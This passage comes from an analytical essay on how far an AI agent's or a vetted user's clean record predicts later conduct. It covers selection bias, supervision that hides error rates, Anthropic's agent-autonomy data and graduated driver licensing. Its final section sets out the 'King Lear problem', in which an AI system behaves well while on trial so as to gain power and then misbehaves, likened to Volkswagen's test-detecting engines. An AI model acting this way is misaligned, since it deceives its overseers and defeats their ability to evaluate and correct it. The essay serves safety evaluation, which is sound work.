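If the agents differ in ability, the same gate selects a group that is better on average. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 agents have an error rate of 1 per cent and the other 900 have a rate of 5 per cent. About 60 of the better agents pass, and about 69 of the worse ones. The average error rate is 4.6 per cent before the gate and 3.1 per cent among those promoted. The promoted group is still much worse than its perfect record suggests, and more than half of its members are the weaker kind.

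The rule of three does not prevent this mistake, because its 95 per cent confidence level applies to all the agents that take the test, not just those that pass. If 1,000 agents each had a true error rate of 10 per cent, about five would pass, and the rule's upper bound of 6 per cent would be wrong for all five. A company that looks only at those five ignores the roughly 995 that the test correctly failed.

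A company that runs 1,000 copies of one agent can easily combine their records. The copies have completed 50,000 tasks with about 2,500 errors, so the company knows the error rate is very close to 5 per cent and has no reason to prefer the 77 copies that made no errors. If the agents are different, the company can give new tasks to those that passed and use only the new results to estimate how often they fail. If the 77 identical copies were retested this way, about six would complete another 50 tasks without an error.

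Dropouts can bias a record in much the same way. Suppose a developer admits 1,000 users and 30 of them misuse the model. By the end of the quarter 200 users have left, including 25 of the 30, some suspended by the developer and others who closed their accounts to avoid attention. If the developer reports only on the 800 current users, it will count five misusers, or 0.6 per cent, when the rate among everyone it admitted is 3 per cent. The developer can avoid this error by fixing the list of users on the first day and counting everyone on it, but it will still not know what the early leavers would have done had they stayed.

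Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely, as they did under the Digital Apprentice rule. If the company lets an agent with a 5 per cent error rate try the 50 tasks ten times, its chance of passing at least once rises from 7.7 per cent to about 55 per cent. The company may allow repeated attempts without realising it. Each time an engineer changes the agent's instructions after a failure and reruns the test, the agent gets another attempt, and if the changes did nothing, the eventual pass is pure luck. Likewise, a rejected applicant may reapply with a slightly different account of the project until a tired reviewer lets him in.

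A stricter gate can compensate for repeated attempts if the company counts them. To give such an agent less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, the company should require 59 clean tasks if the agent gets one attempt and 103 if it gets ten.

### Adjusting for recorded traits

Analysts can sometimes correct for vetting by giving more weight to the kinds of applicants the developer rarely admitted. Suppose the 100,000 applicants consist of 20,000 companies and 80,000 individuals. The developer admits 8,000 companies and 2,000 individuals, and one admitted company and one admitted individual misuse the model.

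Each company admitted stands for 2.5 companies that applied, and each individual admitted stands for 40 individuals. The estimated number of misusers among all applicants is therefore

1 × 2.5 + 1 × 40 = 42.5,

or 0.04 per cent, about twice the rate among members. The weight is one divided by the chance of admission. The estimate is also fragile, because a second case of misuse by an individual would raise it from 42.5 to 82.5.

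The adjustment works only if the people admitted resemble those left out, apart from traits the analyst has accounted for. If reviewers rejected people who sounded dishonest on the phone and wrote nothing down, the 2,000 people admitted are more honest than the 78,000 left out, and giving them more weight will not correct for that. A developer is better placed than a court here because it can require reviewers to record every reason for a decision.

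The adjustment also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of admission, a condition called overlap. If the developer had admitted none of the 80,000 individuals, the number each admitted individual stands for would be 80,000 divided by zero, which is undefined. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that selective labels often break this condition because experts always reject the clearest cases. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so no amount of data on released defendants will show how they would behave if released.

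Statistical software may still estimate misuse among people unlike anyone admitted. A program that has learned how misuse varies with experience among companies can apply the same pattern to individuals, and its estimate may be right. But nobody has checked whether the pattern holds for individuals, and the record contains no data that could reveal an error.

Access programmes violate the overlap condition by design. Red Team Access excludes individual researchers, so Anthropic could not learn how they would behave there by statistically adjusting its data on the organisations it admits.

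The two requirements are also hard to meet together. If a developer admits people by a fixed checklist, the analyst knows every reason for a decision, but applicants with the same answers all get the same result, so those admitted and those left out don't overlap. If reviewers use their own judgement, similar applicants may get different results, but perhaps because the reviewers noticed something they didn't record. Admitting some applicants at random would meet both requirements.

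### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

When reviewers disagree about whom to admit, a developer can learn something about the applicants whom some of them would reject. Suppose a developer divides 20,000 applications at random between two reviewers. The strict one admits 1,000 of her 10,000 applicants, and two of those admitted misuse the model. The lenient one admits 3,000 of his 10,000, and 12 misuse it.

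Because the developer divided the applications at random, the two groups should be similar. The lenient reviewer admitted 2,000 more people and had ten more cases of misuse, so

rate among the extra people = (12 − 2) ÷ (3,000 − 1,000) = 0.5%.

The misuse rate of 0.5 per cent is higher than both the strict reviewer's rate of 0.2 per cent and the lenient reviewer's rate of 0.4 per cent. If the lenient reviewer would also have admitted everyone the strict reviewer would, 0.5 per cent is the misuse rate among borderline applicants, whom only the lenient reviewer would accept. A developer needs this figure to decide whether to adopt the lenient reviewer's standard everywhere.

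Estimating the rate for all applicants is harder. Chen and colleagues prove that a formula of this kind gives that rate only if, among people with the same recorded traits, the difference in reviewers' leniency is unrelated to how risky an applicant really is. Real reviewers will seldom meet this condition, since they disagree about borderline cases and agree about obvious criminals. If the 7,000 applicants whom the lenient reviewer rejected included 200 criminals, the true rate in his group would be 212 in 10,000, or 2.1 per cent, about four times what the formula gives.

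Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate what the misconduct rate would be if all defendants were released. A judge who released nearly everyone would see a rate close to this among the people she released. No judge is that lenient, so they measure how misconduct among released defendants changes as judges become more lenient, and extend the trend. They do this separately for white and Black defendants in New York so that they can compare people who were equally likely to misbehave. They conclude that at least 62 per cent of the gap in release rates came from judges releasing equally risky white and Black defendants at different rates.

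The method suits New York because some judges there release most defendants, so the trend doesn't have to be extended far beyond the data. It would have to be extended much further for the two reviewers. Misuse was 0.2 per cent when 10 per cent of applicants were admitted and 0.4 per cent when 30 per cent were. A straight line through these points gives 1.1 per cent when everyone is admitted, more than double the other estimate from the same data, and two points are not enough to establish whether the line should be straight.

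If the developer assumes nothing about the shape of the trend, the lenient reviewer's figures still narrow the possible range a little. The overall misuse rate in his group must lie between 0.12 per cent, if none of the people he rejected would misuse the model, and 70.12 per cent, if all of them would. The strict reviewer's figures give a range of 0.02 to 90.02 per cent. Since the two groups of applicants are alike, the narrower range applies to both. In general, the range is as wide as the share of applicants the most lenient reviewer rejects.

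All of this depends on assigning applications to reviewers at random. If the developer sends difficult applications to its most experienced reviewer, any difference in misuse may come from the applications rather than the reviewers' decisions. Reviewers must also affect conduct only through their decisions about whom to admit. If one reviewer watches the people he admits more closely than his colleagues watch theirs, he may deter misuse, and a comparison would wrongly credit his judgement of character.

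### When all the experts agree

If no expert would ever admit a certain kind of applicant, the developer can't learn anything about that kind by comparing reviewers. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome. They first estimate the chance that an expert would make the decision that reveals the outcome. When that chance is below a small threshold, such as 5 per cent, they fill in the outcome that the experts evidently expected. They can then adjust the rest of the data by weighting.

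The researchers tried this with calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. For investigated reports, the researchers could see whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Filling in missing outcomes did not change the computer model's measured performance, probably because workers were confident about dismissing only a few calls.

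The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and a test on investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem. An AI developer that checks a new screening tool only on its current members could easily overrate the tool, as with the credit-scoring models that Kozodoi and colleagues studied.

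The method's weakness is that it assumes experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a prejudice, and that the observed data alone cannot show whether they do. If every reviewer at a company believes that self-employed researchers are dangerous, the method will record all those researchers as misusers, and the resulting data will appear to support the company's policy.

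The method also requires experts to base their decisions on predictions of the outcome in question. If OpenAI's reviewers consistently passed over students because large firms would be more useful, it would be wrong to count those students as likely criminals.

### When the vetting stays the same

Selection bias doesn't undermine every use of a trusted-access record. If a developer plans to admit another 10,000 people from the same sort of applicants, using the same checks, its first 10,000 members are a sound guide to the next. It should expect about two cases of misuse, though the number could vary by chance. It doesn't need to know what the rejected applicants would have done, because it isn't going to admit them.

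The developer can fairly add that vetting is meant to select people who differ from the public, just as a hospital tries to hire surgeons who are better at surgery than the applicants it rejects. If the restricted model is safe in the hands of those who pass the checks, the programme is working, and the objection applies only when someone uses the programme's record to justify dropping the checks.

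A bad record among vetted users is also useful evidence about everyone else. If the checks work at all, the people left out are on average more likely to misuse the model, so the misuse rate among vetted users underestimates the rate for all applicants. Serious misuse by vetted users therefore gives a developer a strong reason not to open the same model to the public with the same safeguards, while a good record gives much weaker support for opening it.

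However, the misuse rate among those admitted can rise even if the checks stay the same, because the applicants can change. Suppose that vetting stops 90 per cent of would-be misusers and admits everyone else. In the first round, 100 of the 10,000 applicants would misuse the model. Vetting admits ten of them and 9,900 honest applicants, so the misuse rate is 0.1 per cent. By the second round, criminals have heard that the programme is worth joining, and 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are would-be misusers. The same checks admit 100 of them and 9,000 honest applicants, so the rate is 1.1 per cent, about eleven times as high. It would be higher still if the criminals had also learned what the reviewers look for.

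Honest users can also differ from one setting to another. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that many hospitals use to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that outside tests found it missed 67 per cent of patients with the condition, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. They warn that hospitals and other buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's figures, because the vendor usually developed its system for different people or a different setting.

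Anthropic kept its security requirements when it extended Project Glasswing to power, water and healthcare companies. A water company that meets them may be as honest as the software firms in the first group but have fewer people who can tell when the model has made a dangerous mistake. The first group's record is therefore reasonable evidence that the water company will not sell the flaws it finds, but weaker evidence that it will notice when an agent is about to shut down a pump.

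## When tasks and supervision change between stages

Developers who give an agent more autonomy remove some of the supervision under which it built its record. The next stage can go much worse because fewer people are there to stop mistakes, even if the agent and its users stay the same and the log contains every earlier incident. The work may also change, since users who no longer have to approve each step can hand over longer and harder jobs.

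### The agent and its supervisors

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks while people check its work, and 100 of them end in failure, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the people catch 95 per cent of the agent's errors, those 100 failures are the 5 per cent that they missed. Therefore

failure rate alone = failure rate under supervision ÷ share of errors missed = 0.1% ÷ 0.05 = 2%.

The agent made 2,000 errors and people stopped 1,900 of them, so the 0.1 per cent failure rate measures the agent and its supervisors together. Without supervision, the agent would fail twenty times as often, or 2 per cent of the time.

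The result depends heavily on the share of errors that supervisors catch. If they catch 90 per cent, the same record implies that the agent alone would fail on 1 per cent of tasks, and if they catch 99 per cent, it would fail on 10 per cent. An excellent record can therefore come from a poor agent with very careful supervisors. Removing only part of the supervision can also raise the failure rate sharply. If people check a random half of the tasks, the rate rises more than tenfold, from 0.1 per cent to 1.05 per cent, which is the average of 0.1 per cent with checking and 2 per cent without.

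A record with no failures has the same weakness. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tasks under supervision put an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate of the agent and its supervisors together. The bound for the agent alone is 2 per cent, the same as 150 clean tasks without supervision would give.

A developer can recover much of the missing information by counting corrections as well as failures. In the example, 1,900 corrections and 100 failures add up to 2,000 errors. But this works only if someone can tell which corrections were necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss this problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, where a safety monitor can override a self-driving car. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not prove that the car needed to brake, because braking changed what happened next. Engineers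 have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, for example by simulating the journey without the intervention, and the accuracy of the reconstruction depends on how well they have modelled the other drivers.

A company can sometimes find out what an AI agent's rejected command would have done by running it on a copy of the company's system. However, supervisors also prevent errors in ways that leave no trace. An engineer who rewrites an ambiguous instruction before the agent starts may have prevented a serious mistake, but the log will record only a successful task.

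Salako and Muhammad also warn against logs that count failures without recording their type. Braking for no reason and missing a pedestrian are both monitor failures, but the second is far more dangerous. They show that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Anthropic's study of agent use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely people supervise agents in ordinary use. One of its two sources is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not join the actions into complete tasks. The other source is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions but nearly all the work is software.

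To protect privacy, Anthropic's staff did not read the customers' data. They used Claude to assess how complex and risky each tool call was and whether a person was involved.

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure | Explanations that Anthropic offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions | Growing trust; manual approval is the default, so some users may just be changing a setting |
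| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users | A shift from approving to monitoring; possibly harder tasks |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 67%, on complex tasks | 87%, on the simplest tasks | Approving each step is impractical in long tasks; experienced users may bring more of the complex ones |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users may still be overseeing the agent even though they approve fewer actions in advance, because they watch it and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a user who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But not every interruption catches an error. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received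 enough help to carry on alone. The study does not give the share of harmful actions that users stopped, which a developer would need to work out how the agent would do without their intervention.

Across all tasks, 80 per cent of tool calls seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a human in the loop. The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the method, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

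Only 0.8 per cent of actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks containing one could be much larger. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical session has about four prompts, each of which sets off around ten actions. If 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible and spread randomly, about 27 per cent of these 40-action sessions would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because such actions tend to cluster, and the 0.8 per cent comes from a different set of users. Even so, a developer deciding whether to let an agent finish whole tasks alone should also count how many tasks include an irreversible action.

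### Who the experienced users are

The people with 750 sessions are a selected group, so the rise in automatic approval does not necessarily show that a typical user learns to trust the agent. The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable, or who had little use for it, would rarely have reached that number.

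This kind of selection could produce the whole rise. Suppose that 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always use automatic approval and 800 never do. If 150 of the 200 and 200 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, the share using automatic approval rises from 20 per cent to 43 per cent, although nobody has changed their habits. Real users probably do come to trust the agent more, as Anthropic believes. The company could separate the two explanations by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

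Either way, good results among these users would be weak evidence for making automatic approval the default for beginners. If veterans have learned when to step in, beginners have yet to do so, and if veterans were confident and skilled from the start, many beginners will never be like them.

Users also choose which tasks to delegate. An engineer might let an agent act without asking while it tidies test files, then go back to approving each action when it works on a live database. The automatically approved work would then have a good record partly because she kept the dangerous work out of it, much as the lender turned away the riskiest applicants.

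Anthropic acknowledges that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, and that it cannot measure a customer's experience outside Claude Code. It also warns that its findings may not apply to other companies' models or to work outside software, and that some of the riskiest actions in its data were probably security tests. It does not mention users who gave up among its limitations, but it recognises that a changing population can affect its figures. The longest periods of independent work became somewhat shorter from mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that one possible reason is the arrival of new Claude Code users, whose total number doubled between January and mid-February.

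The follow-up study looked at how well users understand the task, rather than how long they have used the tool. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task from the transcript, then judged whether the session succeeded and whether there was hard evidence for this, such as passing tests. On similar tasks, novices had a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or better had one in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, the rates were 4 per cent for novices and 15 per cent for experts.

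The same product therefore seems to do about twice as well with a user who understands the problem. Some of the gap may come from the method, because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that goes badly for other reasons could make a competent person look like a novice. The study also measured success, and an agent can fail at a task without doing any damage.

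### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than they have in practice. If so, a developer could relax supervision with less worry than the earlier arithmetic implies.

Claude Code usually works only briefly before it stops, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. This suggests that users were discovering abilities that existing models already had. However, this evidence covers only the longest 0.1% of turns, for which users had presumably picked work they thought the agent could do.

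Anthropic's own staff provide a second piece of evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Results evidently could improve while staff intervened less. But the staff may have become better at using the tool, and the product also improved, so the figures do not show what would have happened if staff had intervened less from the beginning. They also do not show how a session with no interventions would go.

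The third comparison is with tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic says this estimate is not directly comparable with its own figures, because METR measures how long a person would need and Anthropic measures how long the model runs. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences. A 50 per cent success rate would be much too low for most work that nobody checks.

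These findings support the claim that models could finish longer tasks than most people give them, but none of them measures harm, so they do not show that models could do so safely without supervision. OpenAI's long-running model was also very capable, and its ability to keep working was part of what made it dangerous when it was blocked by a restriction.

In the follow-up study, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Most of the agents' good results therefore come from executing human plans. These results are weaker evidence of how an agent would perform if it set its own goals within a project, even with the same tools.

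An agent can limit its autonomy by asking questions, which would reduce the danger of removing approvals. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. But questions help only if somebody is available to answer them. An agent that works overnight must wait until morning or guess, and a record in which it always received an answer does not show how well it guesses.

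### Learner drivers before and after the licence

Young drivers are a useful comparison because researchers can observe the same person with a supervisor and then without one. Gershon and colleagues installed cameras and sensors in family cars in Virginia and followed 90 teenagers from the start of their learner's permits through their first year of driving alone. They also recorded 131 parents driving the same cars on similar roads.

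*Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license*, from NICHD, the US health institute that led the research, reports that the teenagers were eight times more likely to have a crash or near miss in their first three months with a licence than in their last three months with a permit. They were also four times more likely to accelerate rapidly, brake suddenly or turn hard.

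With a parent in the car, the teenagers' rate of crashes and near misses had been 1.67 times the adults' rate, but the confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 2.82, so the difference could have been due to chance. A rule that licensed anyone whose record matched an experienced driver's would therefore have passed these teenagers as a group, shortly before their risk rose eightfold.

Selection cannot explain the rise, since the teenagers were the same people throughout. Their own behaviour probably changed when their parents were no longer in the car. Gershon told the journalist Rapaport that teenagers drive more safely with a parent aboard even after they have a licence, when the parent is presumably no longer teaching them. These teenagers may also have driven to different places, or with friends in the car. If the parents' absence were the only change, parents would have been preventing seven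 of every eight crashes and near misses.

The teenagers drove more riskily in daylight and on dry roads than at night or on wet ones, so harder conditions did not account for the risky driving. They may have taken more care when the danger was obvious. Their rate of crashes and near misses did not fall during the first year, although risky driving declined modestly. Gershon pointed out that teenagers cannot learn some skills until they drive alone. Similarly, an AI agent's supervised record does not show whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes if a person always steps in first.

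Youth, too, is only part of the explanation. Shults, Olsen and Williams (2015), in *Driving Among High School Students*, report that drivers of any age have their highest crash risk in the first months of independent driving, though the risk is greatest for the youngest teenagers.

In *Learner Driver Experience and Teenagers' Crash Risk during the First Year*, Ehsani, Gershon and colleagues later studied which parts of the supervised record predict crashes. Learners who often braked or turned abruptly went on to have more crashes but, surprisingly, those who made more driving errors had fewer. Every six or seven additional errors were associated with a 56 per cent lower crash risk, though the confidence interval was wide, from 14 to 78 per cent. Perhaps these learners had practised in more difficult situations, or their parents had corrected them more. The result is a reason not to promote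 whoever made the fewest errors under supervision without checking what they were doing at the time, though it does not mean that mistakes make people safe.

The study shows that supervised and unsupervised records can differ greatly, even when researchers measure the same individuals carefully. The eightfold rise itself does not apply to AI agents, because they do not speed to impress friends as human drivers may.

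### What graduated licensing achieved

Graduated driver licensing is a staged scheme for reducing this risk. In the United States, new drivers under 18 first drive with an adult, then without one, but with limits on night driving, young passengers, or both. They get a full licence only after completing both stages.

Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared fatal crashes across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. Stronger programmes had both kinds of limit. The abstract, which appears in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), gives these results for stronger programmes compared with having neither limit.

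| Age | Rate of fatal crashes with a strong programme ÷ rate without one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 17 | 0.91 | 0.83 to 1.01 |
| 18 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.23 |
| 19 | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.13 |
| 16 to 19 combined | 0.97 | 0.92 to 1.03 |

Fatal crashes were 26 per cent lower among 16-year-olds, who drove under the restrictions, and 12 per cent higher among 18-year-olds, who did not. For all four ages together, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. MDedge reports their estimate that graduated licensing had been associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more among 18-year-olds since the first programme in 1996. The increase at 18 offset about four-fifths of the decrease at 16.

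One explanation is that some teenagers avoided the scheme. The study counted crashes per resident, not per driver, so a teenager who delays learning reduces the rate at 16 without anyone driving more safely. If he then gets his licence at 18, most states exempt him from the restrictions. Masten told Public Radio Tulsa (2011) that more novices were on the road at 18. In California, the share of 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 27 per cent in 1986 to 14 per cent in 2007. But that period begins ten years before the first programme, so the new rules may not explain all of the fall. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that there was little reliable data on the age when Americans get their licences.

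Another possible explanation is that the restrictions protect teenagers so well that they get too little practice. A teenager who has hardly driven at night or with friends by 18 must then learn to do both without supervision. Masten's team did not establish which explanation was right.

In the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers but could do more* (2011), Marshall said that graduated licensing programmes work but were missing a chance to save more lives. Foss added that stronger programmes had much larger benefits at age 16 without a correspondingly large increase in fatal crashes at age 18. The researchers also cautioned that they had studied only fatal crashes.

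Later evidence is mixed. A second study of fatal crashes also found higher rates at 18. But *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* summarises work by Kaafarani and colleagues, who counted all crashes before and after a 2007 graduated licensing law. Crashes fell by 37 per cent among drivers aged 16 and 17, 25 per cent among those aged 18 to 20, and 15 per cent among those aged 25 to 29. If the fall among the oldest group reflects general improvements in road safety, the law may have helped the 18-to-20 group too.

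Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) studied 136,643 people in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*. They found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to complete the full training programme, did better in the licence examination than exempt applicants aged 18 to 24. The training may be the reason, but people who wait until 18 may also differ in other ways, such as how much they have been able to practise.

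Anyone who had studied only the 16-year-olds would have judged the scheme a clear success. A developer evaluating a staged scheme for AI should also measure harm in the later stages and among people who bypass the scheme, such as users who switch to a competitor's less restricted model.

### Reweighting by task type

If only the mix of tasks is going to change, a developer can adjust its old record to fit. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, express a system's overall failure rate as a weighted average:

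overall rate = sum over all task types of (share of tasks of that type × failure rate for that type).

To estimate the rate in a new setting, the developer keeps the failure rates and changes the shares. The following example combines invented failure rates with real data from Anthropic's follow-up study on how what people used Claude Code for changed between October 2025 and April 2026.

| Type of work | Share in October | Share in April | Failure rate (invented) |
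|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or configuring it | 14% | 21% | 2.0% |
| Writing and data analysis | About 10% | About 20% | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 43% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.57% | 0.72% | |

The failure rate rises by about a quarter because users have begun to bring different work, even though the agent has become no worse at anything and nobody decided to start a new stage. A developer should therefore check the mix of tasks within a stage as well as at each gate.

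A more deliberate change can have a much larger effect. If the next stage admits only companies that want an agent to operate their software, the expected rate is 2 per cent, three and a half times the October figure. There is also less relevant evidence, since only 280 tasks in a record of 2,000 with October's mix involved operating software. If all 280 went well, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.1 per cent for such work, compared with 0.15 per cent from a clean record of all 2,000.

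Reweighting assumes that each type of task has the same failure rate in both settings, which requires tasks of the same type to be equally difficult in both. Deploying a hobbyist's website and deploying a hospital's records system may both count as operating software, even though they differ in difficulty. If the record contains no tasks of some type, it provides no failure rate to reweight.

A change in supervision breaks the assumption for every type of task, but by different amounts. Suppose a supervised agent fails on 0.1 per cent of its programming tasks and 0.1 per cent of its legal research tasks. If people catch 95 per cent of the programming errors, because they can run the code, but only half of the legal ones, the agent alone would fail on 2 per cent of programming tasks and 0.2 per cent of legal ones. The failure rate would rise by the largest factor in the work that people had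 checked best. The developer would therefore need to know what share of errors its supervisors catch in each type of work to estimate how often the agent would fail without them.

### Reusing an old record

Sometimes a developer cannot measure how a new setting differs from the old one but has good reason to think it is no harder. Industrial practice has often treated the record from the old setting as either fully valid or worthless. The safety standard IEC 61508, for example, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako and colleagues think this is too strict, because evidence from a slightly different setting is still relevant, though less so.

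In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use conservative Bayesian inference to take a middle course for self-driving cars. In their example, a car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter will now drive there in spring and summer with the same software. They want to show that the car will fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, where a scenario is a short sequence of traffic events.

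The engineers start out 80 per cent confident that the car's failure rate in winter is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and equally confident of the same limit in summer. They are also 90 per cent confident that the car is no worse in summer than in winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. From these beliefs, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 failure-free summer ones.

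Salako and colleagues' earlier formula shows why the old record is much weaker evidence than a new one. Suppose the car has completed 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer scenarios without a failure. The most pessimistic distribution of the engineers' beliefs covers four cases.

| Case | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Belief beforehand | Chance of both clean records | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
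| Good in both seasons | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 88.7% | 62.1% |
| Perfect in winter, inadequate in summer | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 81.9% | 8.2% |
| Inadequate in both | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Useless in winter, good in summer | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The confidence that the car is good enough for summer is the share of the total that comes from the good cases:

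62.1 ÷ (62.1 + 8.2 + 3.0) = 84.7%.

With the 200 summer scenarios alone, it would have been 82.7 per cent. The winter record helps by making it unlikely that the car is inadequate in both seasons, but it doesn't rule out a car that is perfect in winter and inadequate in summer, which the engineers' 90 per cent confidence still allows.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a larger gain for the same records, from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent. But the four cases satisfy every condition they list, so the guaranteed confidence cannot be higher than 84.7 per cent, which is the safer figure to use.

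By the same formula, confidence rises with a longer winter record only until it peaks at about 85.8 per cent with roughly 2,200 scenarios, then falls. With 10,000 it is 75.5 per cent, lower than the engineers' confidence before any driving. This happens because such a long clean record fits a car that never fails in winter slightly better than one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and in the worst case the car that never fails in winter is inadequate in summer. Few engineers would find that combination so plausible. Salako and colleagues consider odd results like this useful because they prompt assessors to check whether the beliefs they wrote down include everything they know.

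The belief that the new setting is no harder also has to be strong. In the cases Salako and colleagues studied, strengthening it made no difference as long as it remained weaker than the belief that the system met its target in the first place.

For AI agents, the main difficulty is that staged schemes usually move from easier conditions to harder ones. The first stage has more supervision, safer tasks and more careful users, so a developer can seldom claim that the next will be no harder. The method suits moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Salako and colleagues give the examples of adding an independent safety monitor and moving a system from a deliberately stressful test to ordinary use. If a company's agent had handled disputed insurance claims with human approval, the company might reasonably reuse that record when giving the agent simpler claims with people still approving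 each decision, but it could not use the same argument to remove the approval step.

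## When a system may behave well because it is on trial

An AI system that behaves well because it is on trial may behave worse once the trial ends, even if the developer keeps the users, tasks and supervision the same. Similarly, a new employee may arrive early every day of a three-month probation and start coming in late once the job is permanent. The attendance record from those three months is accurate, but it only covers how the employee behaved while they could still lose the job.

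### The King Lear problem

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, warns that an AI system's good behavior during testing may not predict its behavior once it has more power. He names the problem after Shakespeare's *King Lear*, in which the king gives up his throne to two daughters who flattered him while he was deciding, and who treat him with contempt once they have power. While people are testing AI systems, they decide which ones to change, shut down or release. Later, those systems may do much of the economy's work with little supervision, and people may no longer be able to take back control. A system with an ambitious aim might even calculate that behaving well in every test is the best way to reach that position.

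Karnofsky distinguishes this from the Lance Armstrong problem, in which misconduct during the trial goes unnoticed. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while officials caught many of his rivals doping, and investigators later concluded that he had doped throughout his career. Closer monitoring would help to catch someone like Armstrong, but it would do much less about Lear's daughters, because their misconduct had not yet begun.

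Volkswagen similarly programmed its engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found out by testing cars on the road and by working out what the software did. Both methods are hard to use on the most dangerous AI systems, because nobody can safely give a system a real chance to seize control to see what it does, and researchers still struggle to work out what a model is doing internally.

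The problem is much less serious when the developer can reverse a promotion. If a company lets an agent make payments of up to $100 without approval and the agent abuses this, the company loses a little money and withdraws the permission. Customers can pose the same problem, since someone who wants a hacking model for a robbery has a strong incentive to behave perfectly at the lower access tier.

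### How far a clean record lowers suspicion

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent would misbehave seriously after a promotion. Call an agent like that untrustworthy, and let s be the chance that an untrustworthy agent would get through the trial without a slip that anyone noticed. If a trustworthy agent never slips, then after a clean trial

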